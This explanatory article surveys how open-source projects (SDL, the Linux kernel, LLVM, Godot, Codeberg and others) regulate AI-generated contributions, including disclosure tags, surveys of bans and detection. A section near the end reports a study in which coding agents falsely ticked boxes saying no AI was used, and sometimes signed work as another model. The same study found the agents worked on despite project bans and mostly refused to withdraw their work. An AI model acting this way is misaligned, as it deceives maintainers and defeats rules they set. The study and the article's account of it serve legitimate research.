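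Cro expects to adjust Zig's policy as the maintainers learn more, and the Godot Foundation promises to re-evaluate its rules as AI tools develop. If AI ever did most of the reviewing well, both projects would need fewer new maintainers and would have less reason to spend an hour on each beginner.

Gordon gave a different kind of reason in September, when he wrote that SDL's maintainers want to interact with real humans. Cro wants newcomers to write their own code so that some of them will become maintainers. A contributor who sends one handwritten fix and never returns doesn't serve Cro's goal, but would still give Gordon the human contact he asked for.

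## The Linux kernel, which allows AI-generated code with disclosure

Linus Torvalds created the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and has the last word on what goes into it. He doesn't mind how contributors write their code as long as they understand it. In April 2026, the month of SDL's ban, It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reported that Linux 7.0 had shipped with a rule allowing AI-generated code if contributors labelled it. Torvalds had merged the text of the rule on 10 February, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*.

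The label lasted about eight months. In October the kernel's leading maintainers agreed to drop it because few contributors used it, though they still want to know how people made their patches.

### Who signs off a patch

Every kernel patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, which Vim's maintainers only recommend. The person who adds it certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the line because only humans can legally certify this. The human who signs must review all the AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible with the kernel's and take full responsibility for the patch.

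Suppose the player with the faulty controller discovers that the crash comes from the kernel's driver and not from SDL. Claude writes the repair and she checks it. Under the February rule, her commit message might have looked like this invented example:

```
HID: examplepad: stop the rumble timer on unplug

The timer can fire after the driver has freed its memory,
which crashes the machine. Cancel the timer first.

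Fixes: 1a2b3c4d5e6f ("HID: examplepad: add rumble support")
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-6 sparse
Signed-off-by: Ana Player <ana@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Ben Maintainer <ben@example.org>
```

The first line gives the part of the kernel (HID covers controllers, keyboards and mice), the driver and the change. The paragraph below it describes the fault and the repair. "Fixes" identifies the commit that introduced the fault, so maintainers of older kernels can tell whether they need the repair.

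The "Assisted-by" tag records the AI tool and the model version, followed by any specialised analysis tools, such as Sparse, which checks C code for certain mistakes. Contributors leave out ordinary tools such as editors and compilers. The tag doesn't show whether the AI wrote the whole patch or one comment. A patch can have more than one of these tags. Bommarito (2026) credited both Claude and Codex in an April patch that updated the kernel's patch checker to recognise the new tag.

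The player's sign-off comes next, followed by that of the maintainer who accepted the patch and passed it on. If the patch breaks something, he will write to her first. The rule sets no penalty for mistakes, so "full responsibility" mostly means that she has to explain or fix her patch, and that maintainers will trust her less if she can't. A developer who sends patches every month has much more reason to care about that than someone who never intends to come back.

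### Sasha Levin's patch in Linux 6.15

The argument over labeling AI-generated code in the kernel began with an unlabeled patch. In June 2025, Sasha Levin, an experienced kernel developer, used the patch as an example in a talk at the Open Source Summit North America. It had gone into Linux 6.15 under his name, but an LLM had written all of it, including the explanation in the commit message, LWN reported. The maintainer who had accepted the patch was surprised, and the other developers found out only because Levin told them.

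According to *Linus Lays down the Law*, YouTube Summaries' summary of a programmer's video about the affair, the 19-line patch replaced an old hash table, a structure for finding stored items quickly, with the kernel's standard kind. The summary attributes a slowdown in the kernel to the loss of a marker called `__read_mostly` in the new version.

The marker groups data that rarely changes. Each processor core keeps copies of small blocks of memory, and when one core writes to a block, the others have to fetch it again. If a table that rarely changes shares a block with a counter that changes constantly, the cores keep refetching the table even though it hasn't changed. The kernel has a variant of the standard hash table that keeps the marker, but the patch used the standard one.

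The summary gives no measurement, so the slowdown may have been tiny, and a person could easily have made the same mistake. Some reviewers were still angry, and one reportedly said he would have read the patch more carefully had he known an LLM wrote it. That complaint is reasonable, because reviewers trust an experienced developer to have thought about details like the marker, and this developer had only checked an LLM's work.

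Levin compared LLMs to compilers, which programmers also distrusted at first. Others wanted disclosure. LWN reported that David Alan Gilbert proposed a "Generated-by" tag. At a summit in late 2025, the leading maintainers agreed that a human must take responsibility for every patch, that they did not want purely machine-generated submissions, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but not to enforce it.

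Torvalds did not want the document to take sides on AI. In January, another maintainer asked for stronger language against "AI slop", and Torvalds replied that documentation would never solve the problem because people who send slop don't label it, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026).

### What maintainers can do with AI-generated code

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* avoids some of the trouble Gordon had with definitions. It exempts spelling corrections, reformatting, mechanical renaming and name completion, so a contributor who lets Copilot finish "SDL_Create" would not need to disclose it. It covers functions from a chatbot, files that an AI wrote and a person tidied, and machine-translated commit messages. Under the guidelines, a contributor who generated most of her code from a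 few prompts should include those prompts.

The kernel allows AI-generated code, but no maintainer has to accept it. A maintainer may treat an AI-generated patch like any other, demand more testing, ask how the model was trained, suggest a better prompt, or reject it outright.

Greg Kroah-Hartman used this freedom in August. Posting as gregkh (2026), he announced that he would not allow patches made with LLMs in `drivers/staging`, a training ground for new contributors. His only exception is for security fixes that the contributor has tested on the actual hardware. This rule is about as strict as SDL's. A likely reason for it, which Cro would recognise, is that newcomers who send Claude's work there get little of the practice the area is meant to provide.

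The kernel's instructions for coding agents differ most from SDL's policy in how they handle bugs. Gordon's April policy let people use AI to find bugs but required a human to write the fix. An agent working on the kernel must write a fix for any bug it finds, because the kernel developers think an AI that can find a bug can nearly always fix it. The agent must also try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, test the fix and report anything it couldn't test. It must never send the result itself. Maintainers then get a tested fix instead of another report to investigate, but they also get more AI-generated code.

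### Why the maintainers dropped the tag

In the spring, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, noticed that its main guide for contributors did not mention the tag. Corbet added a warning that leaving it out "may impede the acceptance of your work", but the warning had little effect.

In July Jeff Layton proposed abolishing the disclosure requirement. He argued that many people ignored it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Kroah-Hartman objected in a mailing-list thread (2026) that he already found the tag useful. Christian Brauner suggested shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", which would remove the advertising. Corbet (2026) proposed this version and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches.

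The maintainers adopted the short form, although a developer in the discussion (2026) had pointed out a drawback. If a court ruled against a particular model, or a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security mistake, the long form would let people find the affected commits. With "LLM" alone, they would have to search every tagged patch. He couldn't guess whether anyone would ever need to find those commits.

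About thirty invited developers discussed the tag at the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October. By then they had figures showing that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes the kernel had taken in up to the seventh test release of Linux 7.3, about 10 per cent, carried the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90 per cent of contributors now use LLMs. His figure is for people rather than patches, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but the maintainers had little doubt that most AI use went undisclosed.

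Linux Stans reports that some contributors had never read the disclosure rule, while others feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed to admit using AI. Corbet said the project should enforce the rule or drop it. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful, but the others preferred to drop the rule. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, which Arnd Bergmann said would help him decide which contributors to spend time on.

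Levin, whose unlabelled patch had started the argument, posted the change to remove the tag the next day. Laurent Pinchart replied that the kernel still needed to make its expectations clear, even if some people ignored them. On 13 October Torvalds sarcastically told him to give up compilers and write in assembly, the low-level language programmers used before compilers. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) quotes him as refusing to make "stupid rules" against tools. But Pinchart wanted disclosure, which doesn't stop anyone from using a tool, so Torvalds mostly didn't address his argument.

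Torvalds also submitted ten patches of his own that day to address a slowdown that occurs when many processor cores read the same file. He disclosed that Claude Code had written the code, the tests and the first draft of the documentation under his direction. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that the patches made an artificial test 23 times faster, though Torvalds expected a much smaller gain in real use. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and Torvalds passed the work to a developer who knew the problem well.

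### What disappears with the tag

By early November, the kernel's instructions no longer included the tag. Contributors were still asked to disclose AI use, because the guidelines on tool-generated content contain a separate request for it, as Pinchart (2026) had noted in July. Summit attendees suggested putting the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers will see it there, but kernel commits don't normally include the cover letter, so a programmer who finds a bug in five years will have to search old emails to learn whether AI wrote the code.

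LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that this also threatens the GPL. American copyright officials expect anyone who registers a partly AI-generated work to identify the human parts. The post predicts that nobody will be able to do so for the kernel, which would leave companies free to make closed-source versions of it. This overstates the danger, because people wrote most of the kernel, as they did GCC, and keep their rights in what they wrote. The tag had also missed most of the AI-generated code, so it never reliably showed which code nobody owns. The post's argument will be stronger if AI-generated code replaces much of the old code over the next decade.

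Changing the rule twice in eight months also has drawbacks. Anyone who studies AI's effect on the kernel will have tags mainly from versions 7.0 to 7.3, in two formats, and from the minority of contributors who followed the rule. Those contributors took a risk by disclosing their AI use when others didn't, and they may be slower to follow the next rule.

Critics who can't accept the kernel's approach have few alternatives. In July, Torvalds told them to fork the kernel or walk away. A fork of Linux would face roughly 300 upstream patches a day, compared with about four for the developers of EVi and Vim Classic.

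### LLVM's human in the loop

LLVM, the compiler project whose code GCC sometimes imports, puts more weight on what contributors do before review. They must read and check all LLM-generated code and text before asking others to review it, and they should be able to answer questions about it. Maintainers consider whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. A 10,000-line patch can fail that test even if every line works.

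The kernel and LLVM both require a human to review the code, which is the main point of their rules. LLVM's maintainers go further by forbidding AI agents, including AI reviewers, from posting in the project's discussions without a person's approval. They also forbid people from using AI on problems labelled "good first issue", which are set aside for beginners to learn from. Kroah-Hartman's rule for `drivers/staging` similarly protects beginners' work.

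A maintainer can't watch a contributor read her code, and if he asks her questions about it, she may use an LLM to answer them, as Zig's maintainers discovered. The rule works best on people who want to follow it but didn't realise they were expected to read the code.

### Would the kernel's rule suit SDL?

SDL's maintainers could quickly copy the text of the kernel's policy, but not the organisation behind it. Companies employ most Linux developers, many of them to maintain the same code for years. Even so, Jakub Kicinski, who helps run the networking code, wrote in August that he and his colleagues were "completely overwhelmed" (quoted in davidgerard, 2026). Meta had given them the budget and access to have several leading AI models review each patch. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, calls the kernel's approach an experiment.

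Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer gave up his memory management role because AI slop wasted too much of his time. If a project with as much corporate support as the Linux kernel loses reviewers, SDL's handful of maintainers have reason to be cautious. Paying for AI reviews might not reduce their workload, since the maintainers who adopted Copilot's reviewer ended up reviewing more.

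The kernel's size also makes its rule more flexible. Linux has about 40 million lines, nearly a hundred times as many as SDL, and different maintainers look after different parts, so Kroah-Hartman can ban LLMs in one directory while Torvalds uses Claude in another. In SDL, the same few people would have to read every contribution, so letting each maintainer decide would do little to settle whether the project accepts AI-generated code.

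The concern Gordon raised in April is also a stronger reason for SDL to refuse AI-generated code than it would be for Linux, because GPL code that an LLM copied may be compatible with Linux's licence but not with SDL's. Code that nobody owns is a bigger problem for Linux, as it is for GCC.

Newcomers may matter most, because the kernel's rule relies on the signer's reputation. That reputation is important to a developer whose job depends on getting patches into Linux, but a game programmer may send SDL one fix for the crash that affected her and never return. Her promise to take responsibility wouldn't help Gordon if she isn't there when the fix fails. He could instead copy Kroah-Hartman's exception and accept AI-generated fixes only from people who have tested them on the hardware in question. That would suit a crash caused by unplugging a particular controller, which the player can test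 in a minute and Gordon may not be able to test at all. But it wouldn't address the wish he had in September to deal with people and not their computers.

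## How common bans are and how far they can be enforced

The maintainers of SDL, Vim and the other projects described so far differ in whether they accept AI-generated code, the reasons they give, the disclosure they ask for and how they treat offenders. The table includes both of Gordon's texts because the main SDL library kept the April one after he wrote a new one for sdl2-compat. The Linux entry shows the project's position after the maintainers dropped the tag.

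| Project | What its maintainers forbid | Main reason | Disclosure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDL, April 2026 | AI-generated code | Licence, false bug reports | Contributors confirm that there is none | Change refused |
| sdl2-compat, September 2026 | Any use of generative AI ("should not") | Art and human contact | Contributors confirm that there is none | None stated |
| Vim | Nothing | None needed | Requested | None stated |
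| EVi | AI-generated code | Avoiding "AI taint" | Not applicable | Permanent ban without appeal |
| Vim Classic | AI-generated code | Ethics, licensing and craft | Not applicable | None stated |
| GCC | AI-generated changes above about 15 lines, except tests | Copyright | Label on small changes | Change refused |
| Zig | Any use of an LLM | Finding future maintainers | Not applicable | Change refused |
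| Godot | AI-generated code beyond minor help, AI-written comments | Reviewers' time | Required for minor help | Automatic ban for vibe coding or unsupervised agents |
| Linux | Sign-offs by AI agents and patches they send themselves | A human must answer for each patch | Requested | None set, but any maintainer may refuse |

Six of these eight projects ban most or all AI-generated code. The eight are not representative of open source as a whole, because bans attract more attention than permission does.

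### About 2 per cent of popular projects

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active GitHub repositories and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including LLVM and Zig. They found 281 AI policies, of which 42 (14.9 per cent) forbid AI-generated code. Most projects have no AI policy, so about 2.1 per cent of the 2,036 projects have a ban. The share must be slightly lower among the 2,000 popular repositories alone, because the researchers chose the other 36 knowing that they had policies, and Zig's is a ban.

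They may also have missed some bans. They read contributors' guides, separate AI policy files and files for coding agents, but they looked further into an agents' file only if it contained the word "policy", which SDL's AGENTS.md doesn't. They also did not search pull request templates, where Gordon put his tick-box, so they could easily have overlooked SDL's ban.

Brabandt's rule for Vim is much closer to the norm. In the same study, 234 policies permit or encourage AI-generated code, usually on condition that a person understands and checks it, and 137 require disclosure. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, instead tell contributors to remove any line that credits an LLM as co-author, because they want the human contributor to take full ownership of the code.

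Gordon's September wish to deal with real people is more common than his April ban on AI-generated code. Hora and colleagues counted 78 policies that forbid AI-written comments, discussions or reviews, nearly twice as many as forbid AI-generated code. Many maintainers will accept code written by AI as long as they can discuss it with a human. Only 15 policies, covering 0.7 per cent of the projects studied, forbid AI for every kind of contribution, as Zig's does and as Gordon's September text seems to.

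Of the 92 separate AI policy files that the researchers tracked, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half of them. Gordon's three changes in five days were unusually quick.

### Why the counts differ

Some other counts suggest that bans are more common, and others that they are less common. In May, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reported on 118 policies from 1,000 popular repositories. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) covered 67 projects and communities that had AI rules by February. Open Source Says No, an online catalogue of bans and other AI policies, listed 22 bans on 11 November and 24 at the end of the month, when it included 221 projects.

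| Source | Projects with a policy | What counts as a ban | Bans | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes, May | 118 | Discouraging AI use | 26 | 22% |
| Hora and colleagues, September | 281 | Forbidding AI-generated code | 42 | 14.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 67 | Keeping AI contributions out of review altogether | 14 | 20.9% |
| Open Source Says No, end of November | 221 | Banning AI-generated contributions | 24 | 10.9% |

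The May figure is higher partly because "discourage" covers milder rules than "forbid". It includes the social network software Mastodon, whose maintainers "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, which a contributor could read as advice. The two studies agree much better if the total includes projects without a policy, since the May figure is then 26 out of 1,000, or 2.6 per cent, against 2.1 per cent in September.

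Hora and his co-authors note that the share of permissive policies rose from 78 to 83.3 per cent between the two studies, and conclude that projects don't seem to be becoming more restrictive. The rise is weak evidence for this, because they changed the categories, doubled the number of repositories and added 36 projects by hand.

Yang and colleagues found 37 projects by searching popular repositories and the other 30 by following links from one policy to another. Maintainers who write a policy often look at well-known ones such as QEMU's, so following links is likely to turn up famous bans. The sample suits a study of the reasons people give, but Yang and colleagues did not try to measure how common bans are, and the 20.9 per cent doesn't apply to open source in general.

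The catalogue depends partly on visitors, who can suggest a project by pasting in its link. In November, its 19 most popular bans did not include those of SDL, GCC, Godot or yt-dlp, a video downloader whose maintainers forbid AI for any kind of contribution. The list does show that other people who make games have bans like Gordon's, including the developers of MonoGame and Fyrox, which are used to build games, and of the games *Endless Sky* and *Veloren*. It also includes stb, the collection of C libraries by Sean Barrett, who persuaded Gordon to write "must not". The stb rule is stricter than SDL's because it bars even bug reports that AI has analysed. Perhaps the oddest entry is a list of add-ons for Claude, whose maintainer received so many pull requests that he no longer accepts AI-assisted ones.

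Policies also change between counts. In August, the maintainers of the search engine Meilisearch required contributors to disclose AI use, according to the text that Hora and colleagues quote. By 11 November, the catalogue listed a Meilisearch rule against considering any AI-generated content from outside contributors.

Some policies are hard to classify. On the Panda3D forum, the maintainer of that free game engine mentioned Godot, another free engine, as one that accepts AI contributions, and a user replied with a link to Godot's new restrictions. Both were partly right, because Godot's maintainers make an exception for minor help and presume that a change of under 15 lines is trivial. A researcher could reasonably count Godot's policy, or GCC's, which has a similar limit, as either a ban or a permission with conditions.

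### The tick-box and detection by eye

If a contributor uses Claude to write a fix for SDL, deletes the co-author line and ticks Gordon's box, Gordon has no way of checking whether she told the truth. The box can remind honest contributors of the rule, and dishonest ones have to lie in writing to tick it.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found that coding agents filling in pull request templates sometimes ticked boxes saying that no AI had been used. When the agent's user doesn't read the form, the maintainer receives a false promise made only by the agent.

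Maintainers can spot some cases by eye. A coding agent may leave its name in the commit message, or a contributor may send 10,000 lines on her first day. But Panda3D's maintainer wrote in *Setting in Place a GenAI Policy* that it is easy to suspect someone of using an LLM but impossible to know for sure. People disagree even about prose, which offers more clues than code. A participant in the same discussion objected to treating a long dash as proof of AI use. He intended to keep using it and did not want people to simplify their language for fear of being mistaken for a machine.

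Some maintainers act on suspicion anyway. Fyrox's maintainers refuse every pull request they suspect of being AI-generated. The maintainers of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, allow AI but reject changes if they suspect that the contributor hid its use.

### Classifiers and false accusations

Researchers have built classifiers, programs that estimate whether a person or an LLM wrote a piece of code. Hora and colleagues think such tools may make it harder to hide AI use, but give no error rates for them. The studies they cite include one on answers to programming contest problems and another on students' assignments. Those are complete programs, which give a classifier plenty of text to judge. An SDL fix may be only four lines written to match the surrounding code, and a person and Claude could well write the same lines.

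Even a good classifier would lead to many false accusations. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 pull requests are AI-generated, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of handwritten ones. It would flag 90 AI-generated pull requests and 45 handwritten ones, so a third of the flagged pull requests would be handwritten. That share would be larger if AI-generated pull requests were rarer. These error rates are invented, and real ones for small patches could be much worse.

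The harm from a false accusation depends on the penalty. If Gordon wrongly refuses a fix, SDL keeps a bug and the contributor loses an afternoon's work. EVi would ban her permanently. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, accept AI-assisted code but put people who send bad AI-generated work on a public list. Other projects may use the list too, so a mistake could also harm someone's standing in those projects.

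Most maintainers who mention a response to AI slop prefer to act against the pull request rather than the contributor. Hora and colleagues found 91 policies that threaten to close pull requests and 39 that threaten to ban people. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, use a gentler procedure. They label a pull request "maybe automated" if it seems to come from an agent working alone, and close it after three days unless a real person replies. This works for them because they only want a human involved. It would not help Gordon, since a person can reply and still have used Claude to write the code.

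Treating people harshly for using AI can also make its use harder to detect. A participant in Drupal's discussion of an AI policy warned that shaming people makes them hide their use of AI, leave or lash out. Torvalds suspected the same of kernel developers who left out the "Assisted-by" tag.

### Do coding agents obey AGENTS.md?

Gordon put SDL's rule in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md so that coding agents would read it. Yang and colleagues tested how well agents comply with such rules. They gave four agents simple bugs to fix in copies of real projects and asked each to commit its work and describe it in a pull request. About 30 of the bugs came from projects whose maintainers ban AI-generated contributions. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

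An agent passed only if it declined the job and gave the ban as its reason, and none did so in 118 valid runs. Across all kinds of AI policy, when the rule was in a file that agents don't load automatically, they opened that file in only 12 of 347 runs.

The researchers then quoted the ban word for word in AGENTS.md, which is close to what Gordon did. GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs, and the other three agents never refused. In another test, the researchers waited until an agent had finished, then told it which rule it had broken and asked it to withdraw its contribution. The agents complied in 13 of 117 runs, including 7 of Claude's 30 and none of GPT-5.5's.

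The test was small, so an agent that refused in none of 30 runs might still refuse about one time in ten over a longer test. The agents did not send anything to the real projects, and newer models may behave differently. But GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, was also the most resistant to requests to withdraw its work, so maintainers can't assume the problem will disappear as models improve.

The agents may also have been doing what their makers intended. A user's explicit request overrides AGENTS.md, and the researchers had asked for a fix. Gordon might say that an agent should at least tell its user about the ban. In their AGENTS.md, the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running LLMs, ask agents to tell users that the project doesn't accept AI-generated pull requests and to point them to the contributors' guide and existing discussions.

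That instruction might work better than a plain ban, though nobody has tested it. Yang and colleagues found that agents were much better at adding a step than at giving up work they had done. When the researchers quoted a disclosure rule in AGENTS.md, Claude truthfully disclosed its involvement in 77 per cent of runs, up from 37 per cent, and GPT-5.5 did so in 76 per cent, up from 40 per cent. Agents should therefore follow Vim's rule more readily than SDL's. However, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, so a count of Claude's credits in a project's history may include some work by other models.

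The researchers advise maintainers who want to enforce a ban to do it outside the agent, for example with a program that automatically closes AI-authored pull requests. Such a program would catch pull requests that an agent has signed, but a contributor could evade it by deleting the signature.

### Is a ban worth having if nobody can enforce it?

In a Panda3D forum discussion, a user proposed rejecting AI-generated contributions. He doubted that the project could keep all of them out, but thought a rule could reduce their number. Panda3D's maintainer objected that rejecting code on suspicion would lead to false accusations, lose good contributions and waste time guessing how people had written their code. The maintainer preferred to review the code itself and require a human who can explain every line.

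His experience had also made him less worried about quality. A few months earlier, he had received a batch of very poor pull requests that he strongly suspected were AI-generated, but the average quality had since improved. He uses Claude himself, mainly to look for mistakes in his own changes when no other maintainer has time to review them.

But his argument about enforcement also counts against Panda3D's own tick-box, which contributors use to confirm that their code is legally unencumbered. He can't check that promise either. He still asks for it because most people are honest and because it makes clear who is responsible if a contributor isn't. Gordon can defend his tick-box for the same reasons.

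A ban enforced only by honesty still saves maintainers work. If ten people are about to send SDL AI-generated fixes and six of them stop when they read the rule, the maintainers have only four to review. But the six who stop are the honest ones, and they may also be the ones who would have tested their fixes. The other four have either not read the template or lied about it. The ban's benefit therefore depends on how many people obey it and what their code would have been like, and nobody has measured either. Hora and colleagues mention a study of 385 AI policies in which disclosure and maintainer engagement increased after projects adopted a policy. Most of those policies regulate AI instead of banning it, so the result is weak evidence about SDL's ban.

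A written rule also lets maintainers close a pull request quickly by linking to the rule. Otherwise, a maintainer who dislikes a 4,000-line patch may feel obliged to explain what is wrong with it. The rule doesn't have to be a ban. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, the draft of LLVM's rule, gives maintainers a standard reply for contributions that would take more effort to review than they are worth. Maintainers can use it without proving that anyone used AI. If the contributor answers but doesn't improve the change enough, maintainers can ask moderators to lock the conversation. Nobody can weigh a change's worth objectively, according to the draft, which leaves the decision to the people who do the work.

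The developers of Strudel, a program for making music by writing code, tried to avoid rules they could not enforce. *Humane post-AI policy for live coding software development* (McLean, 2026) presents their policy, which took GCC's as a starting point. They decline any contribution that includes LLM output and delete AI-written comments, but leave private use of LLMs up to the contributor. A contributor may ask Claude to find a bug, as SDL's April rule also allowed. Gordon's September text forbids that too, although he is even less likely to notice it than to recognise AI-generated code.

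Maintainers, too, can face consequences for disclosing their use of AI. When Panda3D's maintainer said he had begun using Claude around the release of Claude Fable 5, the user who had proposed the ban decided to stay on version 1.10.16 for the time being, making it a kind of personal fork point. Without that disclosure, the user would probably have kept upgrading.

### Codeberg's vote

Code hosts can set rules for whole projects as well as for contributions. Codeberg is a non-profit alternative to GitHub, where EVi began and where Zig and Strudel are developed. It belongs to an association whose members vote on its policies. In July 2026 they voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to change the terms of use to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, meaning those made mostly by AI. About half the active members took part. Members also approved a promise never to train AI on users' code.

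*Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026), a post on Codeberg's blog, gives the reasons. Some are close to DeVault's, and the post links to one of his essays. AI companies' crawlers load every page of every project, including endless variations of the same lists, which slows the site down for everyone. A type of drive that Codeberg once bought for €700 now costs €3,700. The writers also think that people who generate small programs for themselves stop sharing them and improving each other's.

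Their most specific complaint is about projects with one developer and hardly any users. With an LLM, such a developer can produce code as fast as a large team, and some run automated tests and publish big releases as if they had a large team. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues write that these projects can use as much of Codeberg's capacity as its largest community projects, and they don't want to spend donations on such projects.

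This is a good reason to limit the resources each project may use, which Codeberg can measure. It is a weaker reason to ban AI-generated projects, because Codeberg often can't identify them. A vibe-coded project of 300 lines costs almost nothing to host, while a handwritten one with wasteful tests may cost a lot. The ban also won't stop the crawlers or make drives cheaper. It makes more sense as a statement of what software the members want to support, which they were entitled to vote on.

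### r/opensource

The moderators of r/opensource, the largest open source forum on Reddit, went further in October. They stopped accepting posts about AI software and about any other project whose developers use AI, Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*. When asked how they would tell a vibe-coded project from one whose developers only check for bugs with an LLM, the moderator who announced the rules replied that there was no "objective" way and that the moderators would use their judgement.

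The moderators added requirements that are easier to check. A project must be at least a year old, with an active community and roughly three or more contributors. The person who posts it needs a Reddit account that is also at least a year old and a record of significant contributions to the site. Anyone who tries to post and then asks for an exception gets a permanent ban. The moderators expected about 20 such requests a day.

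These requirements also exclude people who don't use AI. One developer had maintained a package without AI for nine years, and it had more than 300 stars on GitHub, but he could no longer post about it because he was its only contributor. More than a dozen people asked whether the Linux kernel was now banned, since Torvalds uses AI to work on it.

The moderators could not tell AI-written text from AI-translated text, so they also told people who don't speak English to find another community. Another moderator, who had learned of the changes only from the site's notifications, publicly disagreed with that rule and its wording. Zig's maintainers have the same difficulty, but they let people write in their own language.

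Smith (2026) argued in *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem* that software teams should enforce quality and accountability without banning the tools developers use. That is reasonable advice for teams that review code, but forum moderators don't review code. They have to decide within a minute or so whether a link deserves people's attention, and they can at least look up a project's age.

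A project's age is a poor guide to whether it uses AI. Vim is more than thirty years old, but a ban on AI use would exclude it for its use of Claude. A minimum age of one year would exclude EVi and Vim Classic, which their developers started to get away from AI, because neither will be a year old until March 2027.
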